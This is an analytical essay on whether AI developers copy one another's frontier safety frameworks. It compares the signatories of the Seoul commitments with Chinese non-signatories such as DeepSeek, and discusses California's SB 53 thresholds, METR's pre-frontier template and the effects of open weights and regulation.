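The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

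When large developers release a new frontier model, they also have to summarise their risk assessments, including the results and how far outsiders took part. They send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

The compute condition excludes many strong models. Magic estimated how many operations several of them used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

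| Model | Estimated operations in pretraining | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 9.7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 × 10²⁴ | 6.6% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 2.95 × 10²⁴ | 3.0% |
| Magic's newest base model | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 1.6% |

By this estimate, V4 Pro was just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations before any later training. All four models were far below California's. Magic says it matched V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the operations, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. If other developers can make similar gains, a dangerous model could stay below any fixed computing threshold.

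The revenue condition leaves a different gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold without having to publish a framework. Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab could be in this position. Apple easily meets the revenue condition, so whether it is covered depends on how much compute it uses.

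If Apple published a framework now, the law might be the only reason. A covered developer must publish one even if no competitor has, and risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Apple's framework would also resemble others because every covered developer must address the same list of topics. Neither the publication nor the resemblance would show that Apple had followed a competitor's example.

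The law does not explain the twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025, since companies published them all before it took effect. Some companies may have anticipated the law when they revised their frameworks. It is harder to tell whether later revisions were voluntary. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from February to May 2026. Anthropic had adopted the policy voluntarily in 2023, but by 2026 the law required it to have one.

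Competitors may still have influenced these developers indirectly, because legislators borrowed the idea of safety frameworks from companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable.

A framework published under SB 53 could provide evidence of imitation if it went beyond the legal minimum. The law requires developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but lets them decide where to set the thresholds and whether to stop training when a model reaches one. A company that adopted a competitor's specific stopping rule would therefore be doing more than the law requires, as would a start-up below the revenue limit that published a full framework.

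### METR's template for developers below the frontier

Cost is a weak excuse for smaller developers that have no framework, because METR has written a draft for them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lets a developer begin with cheap tests and postpone the expensive ones until its models become more capable. The developer can treat a model as "pre-frontier" as long as it meets three conditions:

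- Its general abilities are behind those of leading models at a chosen date, with early 2024 as the example.
- It scores well below leading models of that date and human experts on benchmarks for dangerous abilities.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the threshold scores blank and lists results that can help a developer choose them. On one test of biological laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 percent and GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent. If a developer set its limit at 45 percent and its next model scored 50 percent, the stricter rules would apply at once, even if the model was unremarkable at everything else.

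Developers that use the template publish these scores with each release and forecast how much more computing power would take a model over a limit. They also share the results with an outside auditor every three to six months. A small developer could do most of this with existing tests.

Under the stricter rules, the developer writes a safety case before training a larger model. This is a structured argument that the model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. The developer's own committee and an outside organisation must both approve it. The developer repeats its full tests every six months, or sooner if it uses four times as much effective computing. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it stops frontier development until it can. METR warns that even these rules may not be enough for the companies with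 the most advanced models.

No developer is known to have adopted the template. Magic's policy is similar, with a coding benchmark that triggers stricter rules, but it cannot have been based on the template, which cites work from December 2024, months after Magic's policy appeared. Because METR advised Magic, the policy may have influenced the template. G42, a signatory in Abu Dhabi, also begins with benchmarks that take little effort to run. It presumes that a model is below a threshold if it does worse than another company's model that testers have found to be safe. METR describes its drafts as "illustrative only" and offers to talk to developers that want to write their own.

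A developer that used the template today would have to choose newer reference models or accept the stricter rules almost immediately, because many open-weight models now outperform the leading models of early 2024. Choosing newer models would let the developer keep using tests that need few resources, but it would weaken the policy in the same way that relative tiers weaken DeepSeek's. The limits for dangerous abilities should therefore stay fixed unless new evidence shows that they were too strict.

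The template also needs changes for developers such as Ai2 and LG that publish their weights. Its testing rules already suit these developers because the rules call for testing what an attacker with the full weights could do, including further training. But once a model can help with biological weapons, the template requires security that prevents most criminals from stealing the weights. A developer cannot meet that requirement for weights it has already published, so it would have to decide before publication whether to keep them private.

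## How far peer emulation reaches

The record of the non-signatories suggests that companies rarely copy safety frameworks from competitors unless a government has asked for one. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If companies copied frameworks without being asked, capable non-signatories would have published them.
2. Almost none did in the two and a half years after the Seoul summit.
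3. Therefore, imitation alone reaches little beyond the companies that governments convened.

The count of published frameworks supports the argument fairly well. It is harder to show that unprompted copying would be visible by now, because several other things could have prevented or delayed it.

### How quickly companies copy

Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Close rivals can therefore copy one another within eight months. But governments may have influenced even this early spread, since all three companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Those commitments covered testing, security and public reporting, but not publishing a framework.

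Most of the other frameworks came later. The number of companies with one more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). If the total was twelve, at least seven companies published theirs that year, which was also the year of the Seoul deadline. A deadline would produce such a cluster. Emulation could too, because each new framework makes the companies without one more conspicuous, but it would not explain why the cluster came in 2025.

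Some non-signatories also had less than two and a half years to respond, because a company has little reason to copy the safety policies of OpenAI or Anthropic before it competes with them. DeepSeek became a serious competitor with R1 in January 2025 and published its policy just under two years later. That is slower than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not slow enough to rule out imitation.

### Signatories and non-signatories compared

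The simplest comparison is between the twenty signatories and the seven Chinese companies that train capable general-purpose models but never signed the commitments: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun.

| Companies | Published by December 2025 | Not published | Published by December 2026 | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (20) | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Did not sign (7) | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

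The 2025 figures for signatories come from METR. The 2026 figures assume that no other signatory has published a policy since then, because none is known to have done so. They also count DeepSeek's policy, although the file has disappeared from the company's website. If DeepSeek has withdrawn it, the count for non-signatories returns to zero.

Three of the twelve signatories with frameworks published them before the summit, so the commitments cannot have caused those three. Of the other seventeen signatories, nine published frameworks, or 53 percent. One of those nine, Magic, published before it signed, and excluding it leaves eight of sixteen, or 50 percent.

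If the seven non-signatories had published at the same 53 percent rate, about four of them would have frameworks. None did at the end of 2025, and one did a year later. The difference is large even for such small groups, but it depends on which developers are included.

| Non-signatories counted | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot only | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
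| All seven Chinese companies | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| The seven, plus Apple, LG and Ai2 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| The seven, plus Shanghai AI Laboratory as a publisher | 1 of 8 (13%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| The seven, plus Shanghai AI Laboratory and Magic | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| The first four, plus Shanghai AI Laboratory and Magic | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

In the last row, non-signatories nearly match the signatories, but only because every doubtful case is decided in favour of emulation. The row counts Shanghai AI Laboratory's template as a policy, although the laboratory has not promised to follow it. It also counts Magic as a capable non-signatory because of a document from 2024, when Magic had no frontier model. The second row is the fairest because it includes every Chinese company that could reasonably be called frontier-capable and counts only policies that a company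 has applied to itself.

Some signatories no longer train leading models, so a capability test should apply to them as well as to non-signatories. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index allows this comparison because it covers only leading developers. Five of the seven signatories in the index had a safety framework, and neither of the two non-signatories did. The gap in 2025 was therefore not just a result of including non-signatories with weak models. DeepSeek, one of the two non-signatories, now has a framework.

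Nationality is a more serious problem for the argument. At the end of 2025, none of the ten Chinese companies had a framework, including the three that had signed. Of the fourteen signatories from other countries that had not published one before Seoul, nine had since done so. Home country therefore predicted publication even better than signing did. It is impossible to tell from the seven Chinese non-signatories whether they had no framework because they were not invited to Seoul or because of something about being a Chinese AI company.

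Apple, LG and Ai2 could help separate the two, since they are neither Chinese nor signatories. Their lack of frameworks fits the view that companies need to be asked, but they may also have thought a framework unnecessary because none of them has a model known to be close to the frontier.

### Capabilities behind the frontier

A company whose models trail the leaders has an excuse for lacking a safety framework, because any new danger will probably appear first in the stronger models that already exist. The best Chinese developers were in this position in January 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models that competed with OpenAI's o1, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had already announced o3, which was significantly more powerful.

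During 2025, it became harder to excuse Chinese developers on the grounds that their models were too far behind for severe risks to be relevant. By November, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In December, Stanford HAI wrote that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in capability. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, and much depends on the benchmarks, but neither puts Chinese developers far enough behind to support that excuse.

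Naver, Cohere and Magic all published safety frameworks without having one of the world's strongest models. DeepSeek also published shortly after Concordia AI found its model behind the leaders in every risk area tested. Lower capability can explain some of the failure to publish in 2024, but little of it by 2026.

### The cost to open-weight developers

A safety framework is a greater burden on a company that publishes its model weights. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe how all three released the models with tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. These safeguards let the companies keep their safety promises and still sell the models.

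An open-weight developer loses most of these options once people download the model, and built-in safeguards are fragile. Models can be trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand seems to work better, but a developer has to decide to do so months before it can test the finished model. If a model turns out to be dangerous, withholding its weights may be the only dependable way to keep a promise about them.

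This explanation also fits several signatories. Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute all publish weights and lack a framework, though each promised one. It also fits DeepSeek's relative tiers, since a company that found absolute limits too restrictive might well choose limits that let it keep publishing most of its models.

Reluctance to withhold weights cannot fully explain which developers publish frameworks. Meta published one in February 2025 while it was still releasing its models' weights. Baidu and ByteDance are not known to have published frameworks, though both could have used the same safeguards as OpenAI. Baidu kept its models closed for years, and ByteDance still offers its main Doubao models as a service.

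### Regulation as a substitute

Chinese developers may have seen no need for a voluntary framework because they already answered to regulators. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Its reviewers criticised all three for leaving the question of highly advanced AI to government guidance, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity".

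If regulation takes the place of frameworks, Chinese companies should behave alike whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. They did behave alike at the end of 2025, so regulation taking the place of frameworks best explains the pattern by nationality.

Chinese rules dealt mainly with harmful content and did not do the same job as a framework, which weakens the argument that regulation replaced frameworks. Regulation could have done so only by taking up safety staff's attention and getting companies used to waiting for instructions.

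If that is what happened, it supports the argument more than it undermines it, because companies that do little beyond what the state requires are unlikely to emulate their peers. But it does change the conclusion. Foreign competitors may have little influence specifically where a strong regulator already sets the agenda, and more in countries where companies are freer to define good practice themselves.

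### Private testing

Some non-signatories may have copied their competitors' practices by testing privately or adopting rules they never published. DeepSeek's internal policy must have existed at least briefly before the company posted its summary.

Surveys reveal little about such work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that four companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Two of them had signed the Seoul commitments and two had not, so a company's failure to answer does not show whether it has made promises to governments.

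Hidden practices would matter for judging how safe the models are, but they matter less for the argument, which concerns published frameworks. Other companies cannot copy a policy they have never seen, and customers cannot hold a developer to it. If non-signatories have been testing privately for years, competitors' methods have spread further than the public record shows, but binding public promises have not.

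### Governments and the already willing

The most serious objection to a causal reading is that governments may have invited the companies most willing to write a framework. The signatories would then have published more than other companies even without the Seoul summit.

A similar pattern appeared after the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model in tests or paid people for reporting flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the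 rest.

The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies that signed early did much better than the others, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
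| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

These results don't establish that signing early or joining the forum made companies behave better. Every company in the sample had signed, so Wang and colleagues could not compare signatories with non-signatories, and they had no scores from before the commitments. A company that scored 80 percent in 2024 might have scored the same without making any commitments. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the first group's existing practices were a better match for the commitments.

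Early signing and forum membership also overlap almost completely in this sample. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the six forum members and Inflection AI. Inflection scored 37 percent, well below the average of the companies that signed in September. This is weak evidence that the forum matters more than the date, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff by the time it was scored.

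Other differences could explain the scores too. Apple had five months between signing and the end of the study, while the other companies had at least fifteen. Large AI developers publish more documents of every kind, which gave the researchers more material in which to find something that earned a point. And because the scores depend on public disclosure, a company with good safeguards that disclosed little about them would score poorly.

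The Seoul signatories show a similar pattern. Ten of the twenty had already signed the White House commitments, and eight of those ten had published a framework by December 2025, compared with four of the other ten. Governments may have recruited companies that were already willing, but nationality could again explain the difference. All ten White House signatories are North American, and the only two American companies in the other group, xAI and Magic, also published.

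Some evidence suggests that the Seoul commitments changed companies' behavior as well as attracting those already willing to act. Wang and colleagues found that eleven of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had disclosed nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights, although all sixteen had promised to protect them. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia were among the eleven. They also signed the Seoul commitments, and by December 2025 all three had published frameworks that, according to METR, covered weight security.

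The same companies therefore left a much clearer public record after the Seoul commitments than after their earlier promises to the White House. The White House commitments called for good practices in general terms and mostly did not require companies to publish evidence, while the Seoul commitments called for a particular document by a particular date. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach for future commitments, which they think should be specific and let the public check compliance. The comparison is not controlled, since models also became more dangerous in 2025 and the two studies measured different things. But willingness alone does not explain the difference, because the companies had also been willing to sign the White House commitments in 2023.

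Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House commitments but not the Seoul commitments. None of them is among the twelve companies with frameworks. A general willingness to make safety promises was evidently not enough for a company to adopt a framework, though most of the six do not train models that would need one.

Selection probably explains part of the gap between signatories and non-signatories, and the request itself probably explains another part. The available evidence doesn't allow a reliable estimate of either.

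### Emulation through clubs and researchers

The Frontier Model Forum makes it harder to separate the influence of governments from that of peers, because competitors learn from each other there. After consulting its members, it has published technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice. All six companies that belonged to it at the end of 2024 had a framework a year later, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories.

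This pattern is consistent with peer emulation working mainly among companies that already cooperate. All six members had also made promises to governments in both Washington and Seoul, so it is impossible to tell from their record whether peers or those promises influenced them more. None of the seven Chinese non-signatories was a member, so they lacked one of the main channels through which American companies shared their methods.

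Researchers are another channel, and this one does reach China. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an international effort to agree on priorities for safety research, lists a ByteDance employee alongside people from Meta, Microsoft and G42. This shows that an employee of a company with no known framework takes part in the same discussions as staff of companies that have one, but it is not evidence of what ByteDance does with its models.

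Such contacts can spread vocabulary long before they change a company's rules. Eleven of the twelve frameworks METR examined cover biological or chemical weapons, and most cover cyberattacks. A Chinese researcher writing about AI risk will probably use the same categories. When a company decides it needs a policy, much of the work of writing it has already been done, as it had been for DeepSeek.

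### Tests before promises

Companies may also copy the easier parts of safety practice first, and the White House study offers some support for this. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and all but Apple reported unsuitable uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only Google and Inflection had given enough evidence that their safety teams had real authority.

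DeepSeek followed a similar order, with tests and model cards coming before a policy. On this view, someone who counted only frameworks would have missed more than a year of gradual imitation.

SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases shows little sign that other Chinese companies are following the same path. If they were, their releases should already come with more tests and better model cards. Z.ai and MiniMax have done more than most, but both signed the Seoul commitments. Among the non-signatories, only DeepSeek has clearly gone from tests to a framework.

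### When companies copy a retreat

Competitors' influence does not always make companies more cautious. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped theirs. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that other leading developers stopped too.

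Leading developers pay close attention to each other's safety policies. But a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses customers, so developers have good reason to copy loosened promises faster than demanding ones. Peer emulation may therefore be much better at getting developers to publish frameworks than at making those frameworks strict. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute likewise found a substantial gap between the three companies that had published frameworks before Seoul and later ones such as Meta and xAI, whose frameworks were less complete.

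New frameworks from the leading developers will be weaker evidence of emulation than the early ones were, because developers may now be responding to the law. The institute linked the latest updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

### What DeepSeek's policy adds

DeepSeek's policy refutes the strongest version of the argument, that no capable company will publish a framework unless a government has secured a promise from it. No government is known to have requested the policy. DeepSeek also went further than it had promised in the Chinese industry pledge by stating conditions under which it would withhold a model. If ChinaTechNews is right that this was China's first policy of the kind, DeepSeek could not have copied its rules for open weights from a domestic rival. The companies with comparable policies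 were foreign, and most of them had signed the Seoul commitments.

Competitors also have a lasting influence on the policy, because its tiers depend on what they release. But that influence comes from their models' capabilities and would exist even if none of them had a safety policy.

The evidence against peer emulation is at least as strong as the evidence for it. DeepSeek's policy has closer textual links to an EU code, Chinese ethics rules and a state-backed laboratory's framework than to any competitor's policy. For example, harmful manipulation is one of DeepSeek's four risk areas, but of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list it as a risk. A company that copied the typical framework would probably have left it out.

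Ideas from the signatories' frameworks appear so far to have reached developers that never signed, largely through researchers and official texts, but those developers have rarely published frameworks of their own. Government requests probably explain part of the difference between the two groups, but their effect is too hard to separate from those of nationality, regulation and open weights to say how much.

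The next year or two should provide a better test of peer emulation, because DeepSeek has given its Chinese competitors an example from a company that works under the same regulators, publishes its weights and intends to keep doing so. Its relative tiers would also let most of them adopt a similar framework and continue releasing models much as before. If two more of the seven companies published frameworks, the non-signatories' rate would rise to 43 percent, not far below the 53 percent rate among signatories that had no framework before Seoul. If Moonshot or StepFun were one of the two, and no new rule or official request came first, that would be the first clear case of emulation among Chinese developers. If none of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors follows its example, their distance from American companies and the drawbacks of withholding weights will do little to explain why.
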